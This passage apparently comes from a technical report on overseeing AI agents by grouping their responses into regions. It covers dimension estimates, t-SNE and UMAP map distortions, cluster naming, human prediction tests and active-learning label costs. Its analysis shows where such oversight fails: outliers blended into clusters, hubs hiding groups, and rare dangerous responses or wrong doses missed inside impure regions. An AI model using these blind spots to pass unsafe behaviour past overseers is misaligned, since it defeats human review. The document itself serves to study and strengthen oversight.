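Comparisons between kinds of behavior need the same care. Osman and colleagues cite earlier work in which false answers had a higher local dimension than correct ones. If the false answers also use more varied words, the difference could come from vocabulary alone. A fair comparison would match the two groups in sample size and variety of wording, which would help show whether higher dimension could serve as an automatic warning sign for oversight.

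### Token embeddings and the manifold hypothesis

A single estimate is also misleading if the data don't lie on a smooth surface. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the fixed vectors that a model assigns to its vocabulary before any processing lie on one. On a smooth, nearly flat manifold, plotting the logarithm of the number of other tokens within a given distance of a token against the logarithm of that distance gives a straight line whose slope is the dimension. In all four language models they tested, Robinson and colleagues found tokens where the slope changes in a way that such a surface doesn't allow.

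They also tested a looser model, a fiber bundle, which resembles a surface with some thickness. At short distances, neighbors accumulate in every direction, including through the thickness. At longer distances, they accumulate only along the surface, so the slope can fall with distance but shouldn't rise. They found tokens that violate this model too. Near these tokens, the number of directions depends on the location and the scale.

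Mabrok argues that the problem may be limited to the input. In his six models, MLE overestimated the dimension at the input layer, but from the first processing layer onward it agreed closely with TwoNN, and the vectors were locally almost flat. This matters because an overseer would group processed vectors, not the raw vocabulary. But the estimators' agreement is weak evidence of a smooth surface, because both rely on neighbor distances and would respond similarly to many other shapes. Estimating the dimension separately for different kinds of response would show whether one number is adequate.

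### Low dimension without useful neighbors

Even a correct dimension of zero doesn't guarantee that neighbors are informative. Beyer and colleagues give the example of points drawn at random from the corners of a cube in $m$ dimensions. There are $2^m$ corners, a finite number, so the dimension is zero. But each coordinate is an independent coin flip. The squared distance between two random corners is the number of coordinates in which they differ, which has mean $m/2$ and variance $m/4$. Its relative variance is therefore

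$$\frac{m/4}{(m/2)^2}=\frac1m,$$

compared with $1.4/m$ for coordinates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The corners have the lower dimension and the worse contrast. Among 2,000 random corners of a 768-dimensional cube, the farthest from a given corner is only about 13% farther away than the nearest. Neighbors would become meaningful only if the sample included a large share of all the corners, which is impossible with $2^{768}$ of them.

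Text, like this example, is made of discrete choices, so a proof that its dimension is zero does not show that distances can separate near neighbors from far ones. Nearest-neighbor estimates give a better warning of this problem. For the 2,000 corners, whose true dimension is zero, they would be well over 100, because near and far neighbors are almost equally distant.

Beyer and colleagues also wondered whether real data could have a low estimated dimension and still lack separation between near and far, but left the question open. They tried to estimate the dimension of two real data sets by dividing the space into cells and counting the points in each. This failed because most points were already alone in their cell after a single division of each coordinate. The same method worked reasonably well on an artificial two-dimensional data set inside a 100-dimensional space, giving an estimate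 of 1.6. A low estimate from a working method is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't replace direct checks of relative contrast and of human verdicts on neighbors.

### What an estimate of 20 means for a viewer

If responses varied equally in 20 independent directions, distance would still distinguish similar responses from dissimilar ones. In a sample of 10,000, the median item would be about twice as far from a given response as its nearest neighbor. It would be only about 9% farther away with 768 independent directions, and dozens of times as far with two. An estimate of 20 therefore suggests that searching by distance would work much better than the number of coordinates implies.

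It is less helpful for a person, who can view only two or three dimensions at once. A flat map of two of the 20 directions would show 10% of the variance, and a three-dimensional display would show 15%. Two responses at the same spot on the flat map could still differ in the other 18 directions. Their squared distance would average 90% of that between two random responses, so closeness on the map would be very weak evidence that two responses are similar.

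A better way of drawing the map can preserve more of the neighborhoods, but not all of them. In 20 dimensions, 21 responses can all be equally far from one another. On a flat map, at most three can, so the map has to show some of the 21 as closer together than others. Even plotting all 190 pairs of the 20 directions might not reveal a group of responses that stands out only in a combination of several directions. The number of cells needed to cover a space also grows exponentially with its dimension.

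In practice, the directions are unlikely to be equally important. If a few of them account for most of the variance, a map can show much more than 10% of it. The verdict may also depend on fewer directions than the responses vary along. HalfCheetah's reward, for example, depended on a single angle, and Cheng and colleagues' linear classifier for toxic text reduced each vector to a single score. If a score like that matches human judgment, a person can sort responses along one axis even though they vary along many others.

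The estimated dimension depends on how widely responses are spread in each direction, not on how much people care about the difference, so it doesn't help anyone find that axis.

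## Showing regions to people

A region can be pure and still be hard to judge, because nobody can take in 1,000 responses at once. Most tools show either a two-dimensional map, where each item is a dot, or a list of clusters, each with a name, a short summary and a few examples. A map usually keeps broad topics together but loses most of the finer neighborhoods. Names and examples are easier to understand, but people can be convinced by a description of a group and still be wrong about the group.

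### How t-SNE draws a map

CLRVis used t-SNE for its map, and Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the ease of ranking clusters depends on how interpretable the map is. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out how the method works and prove some of its limits. The program starts by dividing one unit of affinity among each item's neighbors. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the embeddings of two items, the share that goes from $i$ to $j$ is

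$$P_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

The width $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly affinity falls with distance. The user chooses a number called the perplexity, and the program adjusts each item's width to match it. A perplexity of 30 spreads the affinity as widely as if the item had 30 equally close neighbors. Items in crowded areas therefore get smaller widths than isolated items. The program then combines the shares in both directions into $P_{ij}=(P_{j|i}+P_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of items.

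Next, the program gives each item a position $y_i$ on the map and computes a second set of affinities from the map distances:

$$Q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}.$$

The numerator falls slowly with distance. At a map distance of 3 it is 0.1, whereas a bell curve such as $e^{-\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}$ would give about 0.0001. This lets moderately similar items sit far apart, which is necessary because a plane has much less room around each point than a high-dimensional space.

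The program then moves the dots step by step to reduce the mismatch

$$\sum_{i\ne j}P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}.$$

Two dots attract each other if their affinity is higher in the data than on the map, and repel each other if it is lower. The penalty is heavy for placing true neighbors far apart but light for placing unrelated items close together, so a person who lassos a patch of the map may catch items that don't belong there.

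Like t-SNE, the newer method UMAP moves dots by attraction and repulsion. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) write in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that UMAP differs mainly in its stronger attraction, which makes clusters more compact. They mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, using embeddings with 768 coordinates. Both methods produced clusters on recognizable topics, such as video games and mathematics. UMAP separated the large topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out smaller ones, such as individual countries. A plot of the first two principal components, which captured 6.6% of the variance, showed no distinct clusters.

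### Why a flat map must misplace some neighbors

A flat map can't keep all the distances among 21 equally distant items, and it can't always keep nearest neighbors either. If dots $a$ and $b$ on a flat map both have $h$ as their nearest neighbor, they are farther from each other than from $h$. That makes $ab$ the longest side of the triangle $abh$, so the opposite angle, at $h$, is more than 60 degrees. Only five such angles fit around a point, so a dot can be the nearest neighbor of at most five others. By a similar argument, a dot can appear on at most 60 lists of ten nearest neighbors. Nielsen and colleagues found text fragments that appeared on at least 100 such lists, so no flat map can show those neighborhoods correctly.

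In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) ask how many dimensions a map needs if it only has to draw all neighbors closer together than all non-neighbors. They prove that for almost every possible pattern of neighbors among $n$ items, the number is at least

$$\frac{\log_2 n-2}{6}.$$

This bound grows without limit, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough for every collection. But it grows slowly. A plane counts as 3 in the theorem's measure of dimension, and the bound doesn't pass 3 until there are about a million items. Most of the patterns the theorem covers are also far more complicated than those in real data. For a map of 2,000 dots, measurements of actual maps are more informative than the bound.

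### Clusters that look more separate than they are

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE can find well-separated clusters if the data contain them. But clusters that are separate on the map may not be well separated in the data. If every squared distance grows by the same constant $C$, each term in the numerator and denominator of $P_{j|i}$ is multiplied by $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels out, so the affinities and the map stay the same.

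Suppose two items are at squared distances of 100 and 200 from a third, so that one is 41% farther away than the other. Adding 10,000 to both squared distances reduces the difference to 0.5%, but t-SNE treats the two cases identically. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered data set, there is another with exactly the same possible t-SNE maps and a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero. They built such a data set from measurements of 2,638 blood cells. Its t-SNE map was practically indistinguishable from the original's, although its clusters were much less separated. UMAP also produced similar maps of the two data sets.

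This property is useful when the data are noisy, because t-SNE cancels the nearly constant amount that independent noise adds to every squared distance. When Bergam and colleagues sampled two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became nearly equal, but the map still showed two clusters. The artificial blood-cell data also kept every cell's neighbors in the same order, so the clusters on the map came from the data.

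A viewer can't tell from the map whether a difference is dependable or would disappear with a tiny error. Starting with 200 equidistant points, Bergam and colleagues could produce strikingly different maps by changing the distances by about 1%. Reducing the data with principal component analysis first, as CLRVis does, breaks the exact cancellation, but they still got similar maps from data with very different degrees of separation. An overseer should therefore test cluster stability on the original embedding rather than on the map.

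### Outliers and hubs

t-SNE can also hide the behavior that an overseer most needs to see. Every item divides one unit of affinity among its neighbors, however far away they are, so even an extreme outlier has a strong attraction to the other items. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a large sample, the gap between one dot and all the rest can't be much more than 3.3 times the width of the rest. In practice it was rarely more than 0.2 times. They also mapped 5,050 financial records, 50 of which involved fraud. t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the other records, while a plot of two principal components kept most of them apart.

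*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless lists finding outliers among the tasks that t-SNE and UMAP suit, based on earlier user studies and benchmarks. The two findings are compatible if the maps show mild outliers well enough and fail on extreme ones. Even so, a map without isolated dots is poor evidence that an agent has done nothing unusual. Measuring each item's distance from its cluster's center in the original embedding is a better check.

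A single hub can also have the opposite effect and hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the overall mean. It became the nearest neighbor of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map. UMAP was less sensitive to a single point. Adding 220 such points to a collection of 2,225 BBC news articles halved the silhouette score of the five topics on the t-SNE map. Because the researchers placed these points deliberately, the results don't show how often hubs hide clusters in practice.

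### How many neighbors a map keeps

The usual measure of a map's local accuracy is neighbor recall, the share of an item's nearest neighbors on the map that are also among its nearest neighbors in the original embedding. In *The landscape of biomedical research*, González-Márquez, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) used t-SNE to map nearly 21 million abstracts from 768-dimensional embeddings. With ten neighbors per abstract, recall was 6.2%, so on average less than one of the ten was a true neighbor.

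The map still kept most of the information about topics. The researchers used journal titles to give a third of the papers one of 38 labels, such as "surgery" or "virology". They then predicted each paper's label from the most common label among ten neighbors. The predictions were correct 69.7% of the time in the original embedding and 62.6% on the map, compared with 4.3% by chance. Most of the false neighbors were evidently papers from the same field.

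Recall can be higher with fewer papers. *A Large Language Model–Powered Map of Metabolomics Research* reports a recall of 33% for t-SNE and 14% for UMAP, but label prediction accuracy was almost the same, at 56% and 54%. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) also found that recall was usually lower at UMAP's setting than at t-SNE's. The choice between t-SNE and UMAP matters little for judging broad topics, but more when a verdict depends on small differences within a topic. Even t-SNE loses most of the true neighbors in these examples.

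The biomedical map also shows that a region outlined with a lasso can miss much of its topic. Papers on COVID-19 formed a conspicuous island, where about 85% of the papers were about COVID-19 and the rest were about other respiratory epidemics. But the island held only 59% of all COVID-19 papers, and the others were scattered over the map. A person who outlined the island would miss about two in five of the papers that belonged in it. If the topic were a dangerous kind of behavior, missing those cases would be a worse error than including some unrelated ones.

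### What people read into a map

People also draw conclusions that these maps can't support. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis and interviewed 12 researchers who use such maps and eight who study them. They consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbors and clusters, but not for comparing distances between clusters, their density or how well classes separate. Analysts often use the methods for those purposes anyway. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also found that analysts commonly interpret distances between clusters on maps that do not preserve them. Of the papers Jeon and colleagues reviewed, 44% gave no reason for their choice of mapping method, and some interviewees regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism".

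These mistakes could mislead an overseer into assuming that a cluster beside a dangerous one is nearly as dangerous, or that a compact cluster needs less reading because its members are alike. t-SNE gives every item about the same number of effective neighbors, so varied clusters and uniform ones can look equally compact. Borderline items can also look typical. De Bodt and colleagues note that on maps of human genetic data, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. A response that is partly safe and partly unsafe could likewise appear in the middle of a safe region.

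De Bodt and colleagues still defend such maps as a source of hypotheses, comparable to a microscope or a telescope. Maps have helped them find clusters of retracted papers, mislabeled items and duplicates that nobody was looking for. They note that clustering also distorts data, and they advise testing whatever a map suggests by other means. González-Márquez and colleagues tested the COVID-19 island this way. In the original embedding, 81% of the nearest neighbors of COVID-19 papers were also about COVID-19, compared with 64% for HIV/AIDS and 58% for influenza, so the literature really was unusually isolated. An overseer can likewise use a map to decide where to look, then read the items before giving a verdict.

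### Names, summaries and examples

A list of named clusters avoids the distortions of a flat map. A language model now usually writes the names and summaries after reading a sample of each cluster's members, so the reader depends on that sample and on what the model chose to mention. A name such as "medication questions" describes what most members share, but it doesn't show that a few of the answers contain a wrong dose.

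A similar problem arises with topic models, which sort documents by their vocabulary and describe each topic by its most probable words. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced an intruder test, in which people see a topic's top words along with one word from elsewhere and pick the one that doesn't belong. If the topic is coherent, the intruder is easy to spot. Other researchers have since given the test to language models, with mixed agreement between the models and people.

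In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) argue that tests of top words are incomplete because a topic can have a clear set of words and still contain the wrong documents. In their test, a person reads seven documents and 15 keywords from a cluster and names the cluster. The person then rates seven more documents, one at a time, from 1 to 5 for how well each fits the name. Hoyle and colleagues ran the test on 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of bills in the US Congress. They compared MALLET, a topic model about 20 years old, with BERTopic and the neural topic model CTM. For each model and collection, at least four people judged each of eight topics.

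The table shows how far people agreed on which documents fit, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Source of the clusters | Wikipedia articles | Bills |
|---|---|---|
| MALLET | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| CTM | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Wikipedia's own categories | 0.80 | not tested |

People agreed well when the clusters came from clear human categories, so they understood the task. They agreed much less about the bills. Hoyle and colleagues attribute low agreement mainly to poor topics, and found that the topics people disagreed about tended to be too broad or to mix several themes. But they had no human-made categories for the bills, so the difference could also reflect how hard legislation is to read without legal training. An overseer judging an agent's work in a specialized field would face the same difficulty.

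People also agreed with one another more than with the programs' estimates of which documents belonged. For several BERTopic topics, people gave lower fit ratings to the documents that the program ranked as more typical. Choosing examples by a program's score can therefore misrepresent a region.

Hoyle and colleagues then gave language models the same test. On Wikipedia articles, a small version of GPT-4o had a 56% chance of matching the other annotators at least as well as a randomly chosen person did, and on bills the chance was 65%. A model can therefore replace one annotator in a test like this, and newer models may do better. But it gives only one set of answers, while disagreement among several people is a sign that a cluster is unclear.

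### When a good description is wrong

The best evidence that a sensible description can mislead comes from tools that group a model's errors. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested two such tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, on a model that detects objects in photographs. Each tool grouped similar photographs in which the model often missed an object, such as a giraffe or broccoli, while a baseline selected missed objects at random. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups, each shown as 20 photographs, and described where they thought the model performed badly, such as on "broccoli on pizza".

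The researchers then looked for up to 40 photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its overall accuracy for that object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% were correct.

| Source of the groups | Photographs matching the description, out of 20 | Correct descriptions |
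|---|---|---|
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |

Participants found the groups from both tools easier to describe than random errors, but only Domino led to significantly more correct descriptions. How well a description fit the photographs did not indicate whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, about the same as the 61% for the two tools overall. Three people saw each group, and they gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups and three different ones for 30%.

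Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools mislead people by selecting for errors. For example, a model might miss the broccoli on 15 of the pizzas in a group and find it on most other pizzas. An interface that shows only a region's most central members can also mislead people, since the exceptions may all be near the edge.

These error rates don't apply directly to region-based oversight. The participants had to describe a weakness that extended beyond the photographs in the group, whereas an overseer's verdict applies only to a region's members. The two tasks are more alike if the overseer turns a region's name into a rule for future behavior, such as "answers about household chemicals are safe".

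### Where machine clusters match human categories

Names are easier to write and understand if models group things as people do. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with classic psychology experiments from the 1970s, in which people had judged how well 1,049 items fit 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and fruit. The researchers sorted each model's embeddings of the items into 34 clusters. Every model's clusters matched the human categories better than chance. In a typical model's best layer, the adjusted mutual information between the two was about 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or outperformed models 100 times larger.

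The match was much weaker within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues tested whether the embedding of "robin" was also closer to that of "bird", and for most models the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. The layers that separated the categories best also tended to reflect typicality worst. Examples chosen because they are closest to a cluster's center may therefore not be the ones a person would regard as typical.

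Shani and colleagues also conclude that models organize concepts more efficiently than people do, because the models' clusters had a better balance between few groups and small spread. This result is less informative than it seems because they measured spread in the model's own embedding, and k-means, which formed the clusters, minimizes that spread. Human categories were therefore almost certain to score worse. The findings on category boundaries and typicality don't have this problem, but they cover only single nouns and open models with at most 72 billion parameters. People and models that agree on what counts as furniture may still disagree about which answers are harmful.

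Human similarity judgments don't always fit on a map either. In *Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Psychological Spaces* (1986), the psychologists Amos Tversky and J. Wesley Hutchinson examined 100 data sets of similarity judgments. Most of the data on perception, such as judgments of colors or sounds, were compatible with points in a space of few dimensions. Many of the data sets on concepts were not, because one item was the nearest neighbor of too many others, most strikingly when the set included a general term, such as "fruit" among the names of fruits. Human concepts therefore also have hubs, and these hubs are meaningful. A list headed "fruit" can show this relationship, but on a flat map the word can be the nearest neighbor of only five fruits.

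### Testing whether people can predict verdicts

The most direct way to test a display is to ask people to predict the verdicts on members they haven't seen. The tester randomly draws 50 members from a region and keeps them out of the examples and the summary. One person studies the display, gives the region a verdict and estimates how many of the 50 will be exceptions. Other people, who haven't seen the display, then read all 50 in full and judge each one.

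The share of the 50 that match the region's verdict estimates its purity, and the difference between the expected and actual numbers of exceptions measures its legibility. If there are ten exceptions, a viewer who expected none was misled by the display, while one who expected ten understood that the region was mixed and can ask for a finer division. Several people should make the prediction, because Johnson and colleagues' participants often described the same group differently.

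The tester should also check whether people can see where the region ends. Hoyle and colleagues' test can do this with a small change. The viewer reads unseen members of the region mixed with items from neighboring regions, and decides which ones belong.

These results need a baseline because if 95% of an agent's responses are safe, someone who ignores the display and always predicts "safe" will be right 95% of the time. Giving some participants the display from a different region shows how much the correct display helps. The tester should also report accuracy on unsafe members separately, since people can score well overall while missing all of them.

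Detecting rare dangers requires a larger sample. If 2% of a region's members are dangerous, there is a 36% chance that a random sample of 50 will include none of them. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are dangerous, an overseer would have to read about 300 random members and find none that are dangerous. At 75 words each, that would take an hour and a half, so an overseer would have time to do it for only a few regions.

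## Labeling regions and counting the cost

Regions save time only if there are far fewer regions than items and a person can trust a region after checking a few of its members. In the worst case, the number of regions grows exponentially with the dimension of the space, but this doesn't happen if behavior falls into a modest number of pure clusters.

### The worst case and the reply to it

If an overseer divides every axis of the behavior space into four intervals and judges each cell, there are 16 cells to judge in two dimensions, about a million in 10 and about $10^{12}$ in 20. At five seconds per verdict, judging them all would take almost 1,500 hours in 10 dimensions and about 174,000 years in 20.

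Most of the cells would be empty and wouldn't need a verdict, but the overseer would still have to judge nearly as many cells as there are responses. If 10,000 responses are scattered evenly across a million cells, they occupy about 9,950 of them. In 20 dimensions, every response would almost certainly have its own cell, so the overseer might as well judge the responses one at a time.

Real behavior doesn't spread out evenly. If it falls into $K$ pure clusters, $K$ verdicts are enough, however many dimensions the embedding has. Dimension can still matter indirectly, because more varied behavior may form more clusters or less pure ones. The overseer also doesn't know in advance which clusters are pure, and must use some labels to find out. Researchers in active learning, the study of how algorithms should choose which items people label, have worked out how many labels this takes under different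 assumptions.

### Searching a tree of clusters

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, start with a tree of clusters. The top cluster contains every item and splits into two, each of which splits again, down to single items. The program draws items at random from the current clusters, beginning with the top one, and a person labels them. When the labels show that a cluster is mixed and its branches are purer, the program replaces the cluster with its branches. It then draws more items from the clusters that still look impure. At the end, the program gives every item the majority label of its cluster.

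Each label also counts as a random sample from every smaller cluster that contains the item, so splitting a cluster wastes no labels. This works because the program builds the tree before any items are labeled. Many other methods choose items near the current border between labels, which makes the sample unrepresentative. In one of Dasgupta and Hsu's examples, such a method never samples from a group that holds 5% of the data. Its error ends up at 5% however many labels it gets, although another rule of the same kind has an error of 2.5%.

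Their theorem assumes that some set of $m$ clusters in the tree covers the data, and that giving each cluster its majority label would mislabel a share $\varepsilon$ of the items. Let $\eta$ be the extra error that the overseer will tolerate. With the settings in their experiments, the program's error is, with high probability, at most

$$3\varepsilon+\eta$$

after a number of labels proportional to $m/\eta$, apart from a logarithmic factor that grows with the depth of the clusters in the tree. The number of coordinates doesn't appear. It can matter only through $m$ and $\varepsilon$, since the theorem assumes that the tree contains good clusters and doesn't promise that any clustering algorithm will produce them. The guarantee is also loose. If the clusters are 95% pure on average, it allows an error of 15% plus $\eta$.

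Results can be better than this in practice. In a tree built from 10,000 handwritten digits, 50 clusters had an error of about 12%, and the program found clusters that good by labeling 400 images, which is 4% of the set and eight labels per cluster. The method also found rare classes quickly. In a set of 43,500 records from seven classes, the smallest of which made up 0.014% of the data, it found an example of every class with 880 labels, while random sampling needed more than 8,000.

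The savings are largest when the impurity is concentrated in one place. Dasgupta and Hsu analyze an ideal tree in which every mixed cluster splits into a pure half and a mixed half. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, random sampling needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels, while their program needs about $\sqrt{1/\varepsilon}$, ignoring logarithms. For an error of 0.01%, that is roughly 10,000 labels versus 100.

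The method does worst when a cluster stays half good and half bad however finely the program divides it. The program will keep sampling from that cluster, even if splitting a purer one would help more. Dasgupta and Hsu show that the damage is limited. Either the clusters that can improve get at least half as many labels as they would under random sampling, or the error is already no more than about twice that of the best clusters, plus sampling error. A mild form of this problem occurred with the handwritten digits. After about 2,000 labels, the program was left with clusters of easily confused digits such as 3, 5 and 8, and a method that selects borderline images for labeling overtook it.

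Dasgupta and Hsu also tested their program on four pairs of newsgroups, with about 1,000 posts in each group. Raw word counts produced poor clusters. Rescaling the counts or describing each post by its mix of topics produced better ones, and with those the program outperformed random sampling on all four pairs. The choice of representation therefore affected how many labels were needed, even with only two categories.

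### When nearby items usually share a verdict

Urner, Wulff and Ben-David (2013), in *PLAL*, make an assumption about the data instead of the tree. They call it probabilistic Lipschitzness. For two possible labels, it means that a function $\varphi$ limits how many items lie close to the other label:

$$P_x\big(\text{items with the other label occur within distance }\lambda\text{ of }x\big)\le\varphi(\lambda).$$

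For example, if $\varphi(0.1)=0.05$, at most 5% of items have a differently labeled neighbor within a distance of 0.1. For evenly spread data with a flat border between the labels, $\varphi(\lambda)$ is proportional to $\lambda$. If the data thin out near the border, $\varphi(\lambda)$ can shrink faster as $\lambda$ decreases, such as in proportion to $\lambda^n$ with $n>1$.

Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, gives the full analysis. The data lie in a $d$-dimensional cube, which the procedure cuts in half along one axis after another. In each cell that results from $k$ cuts, a person labels

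$$q_k=\frac{2k\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

randomly drawn items, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error and $\delta$ controls the risk of exceeding it. If all the labels agree, every other item in the cell gets the same label. If they don't, the procedure cuts the cell again. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, this takes 60 labels for the whole cube and about 340 for a cell ten cuts down. The number rises because more cells mean more chances for a mixed one to look pure by luck.

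The limit on errors holds for any data. Probabilistic Lipschitzness matters only for the number of labels. After $k$ cuts there are at most $2^k$ cells. If no two items in the same cell are farther apart than $\lambda_k$, then on average at most $\varphi(\lambda_k)\,m$ of the $m$ items are still in mixed cells. The expected number of labels is therefore at most

$$q_k2^k+\varphi(\lambda_k)\,m$$

for any $k$. More cuts increase the first term and reduce the second. Halving the width of the cells in every direction takes $d$ cuts, which multiplies the number of cells by $2^d$. With $\varphi(\lambda)=\lambda^n$, the best balance between the two terms gives a bound that grows like

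$$m^{\frac{d}{n+d}}\left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{\frac{n}{n+d}}.$$

For a million items, a tolerated error of 5% and $n=2$, this expression has the following values:

| Dimension $d$ | Labels | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,500 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 165,000 | 16% |
| 20 | 374,000 | 37% |
| 768 | 972,000 | 97% |

The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. Including them gives a bound of about 18% of the items in two dimensions. In 10 dimensions, the bound exceeds the total number of items, so it no longer guarantees any saving. The bound is an upper limit, so the procedure may do much better on real data.

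The bound depends on dimension even when there are clear gaps between the labels. If $\varphi(\lambda)=e^{-1/\lambda}$, hardly any items lie near the border, and Urner summarizes the bound as $1/\varepsilon$, treating $d$ as fixed. The full bound includes a factor of $(\sqrt d\,\log(\varepsilon m))^d$, which is more than $10^{30}$ for a million items in 20 dimensions. The factor is this large because the procedure divides space into boxes, and in many dimensions outlining even a simple shape takes a huge number of them. A tree built from the data's own clusters, like Dasgupta and Hsu's, can avoid this if the clusters are good.

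Urner points out that other ways of cutting the space produce cells that shrink at a rate that depends on the intrinsic dimension, and expects the number of labels to depend on the intrinsic dimension too. An embedding with 768 coordinates and an intrinsic dimension of 20 would then fall in the third row of the table instead of the last. It would need far fewer labels, but still a large number.

Urner also proves that the procedure needs fewer labels than any method that labels items at random, though it can still need a very large number. For unrestricted learning, random labeling needs at least on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^{1+(d-1)/n}$ labels for the hardest data that satisfy the assumption. A nearest-neighbor classifier combined with PLAL needs at most about $(1/\varepsilon)^{1+d^2/(n(n+d))}$. With $d=20$ and $n=2$, the exponents are 10.5 and 10.1. For an error of 10%, PLAL would need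 less than half as many labels, but still more than 10 billion.

### Giving each region a rule

A mixed region can still be useful if a simple rule separates its good members from its bad ones. *Adaptive Region-Based Active Learning* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that learns a separate rule for each region. The program compares thousands of candidate rules and is more likely to send an item for labeling when their predictions for it differ. It splits a region along one coordinate only when the labels so far indicate that two rules would make clearly fewer errors than one.

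Let $R^*$ be the error of the best single rule for the whole space, $\gamma$ the smallest improvement that justifies a split, $K$ the final number of regions and $T$ the number of items the program has seen. With high probability, the final error is at most

$$R^*-\gamma(K-1)+\sqrt{\frac{32K\sigma}{T}}+\frac{16K\sigma}{T}.$$

Dimension enters through $\sigma$, which is proportional to the number of coordinates times a logarithm. For large $T$, the allowance for sampling error therefore grows roughly as the square root of the dimension. This is far slower than exponential growth, because the program makes a limited number of cuts instead of covering the whole space. The benefit depends on a few cuts along single coordinates being helpful. If none is, the program makes no split and works like ordinary active learning.

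The bound is too loose to predict results. With the paper's settings of up to 20 regions and 3,000 candidate rules, and with 10 coordinates, it exceeds 100% even after a million items. Cortes and colleagues call such terms overly conservative and use a much smaller one in their experiments.

In those experiments on 25 data sets, the program usually made fewer errors than methods that treat the space as one region. It also clearly outperformed the method from *Region-Based Active Learning* (2019), an earlier paper by the same group, when that method used randomly generated regions. On most data sets, cutting along single coordinates worked better than splitting by hierarchical clustering. An overseer may therefore do better to use a few verdicts when drawing regions than to rely on similarity alone. But Cortes and colleagues reduced data sets with many dimensions to 10 principal components,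 so they didn't test the method in a high-dimensional space. They also designed it mainly to improve accuracy, not to save labels.

### What impurity does to comparisons

Impurity does less harm to comparisons between regions than to verdicts on single regions. Suppose that 90% of region A's members are good, 90% of region B's are bad, and a person ranks A above B. If a program draws one member from each, A's member is good and B's is bad in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs. In 18% of pairs, both are good or both are bad, so the recorded preference is arbitrary. The worse item is recorded as the better one in only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of pairs. By comparison, calling every member of A "good" would mislabel 10% of them.

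| Purity of both regions | Correct | Tied | Reversed | Correct, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 2% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 98.8% |
| 80% | 64% | 32% | 4% | 94% |
| 70% | 49% | 42% | 9% | 84% |
| 60% | 36% | 48% | 16% | 69% |

Real users produce more reversals than the second row suggests. In Kompatscher and colleagues' study, 10.8% of the preferences people gave by comparing groups were wrong. In this simple model, regions that are about 74% pure would give the same error rate. The comparison is approximate, because real rewards take more than two values and people sometimes misjudge a whole group.

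A reward model can average out independent mistakes. If a labeler answers 10% of questions wrongly at random, some answers about similar items will contradict others, and the majority will be right. Three such labelers voting on the same question are right 97% of the time, and five are right 99% of the time. Errors from an impure region don't average out this way. Suppose labelers rank region A, which has ten bad members out of 100, above region B, which also has 100 members. A program that turns this ranking into 10,000 comparisons favors A in every one, so the data contain no contradiction that could reveal the bad members. Asking more people to rank the same two regions would only repeat the error.

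Whether the reward model can score the exceptions correctly depends on what they have in common. If they are scattered, and most items like them are in regions with the right verdict, the model can learn the right score from those items. If they share a feature that the embedding misses, such as a wrong dose, they may appear equally often in good and bad regions. The comparisons then contain no information about doses, so the model cannot learn from them to penalize a wrong dose, however many regions people rank.

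Regrouping the items can help with scattered exceptions. CLRVis draws a new map each round, so a pose that landed in the wrong cluster once may land in the right one later. Changing the random seed or the embedding model between rounds would have a similar effect. Neither change helps if all the embeddings miss the same feature. A person then has to label some of the exceptions individually.

### How purity changes as categories multiply

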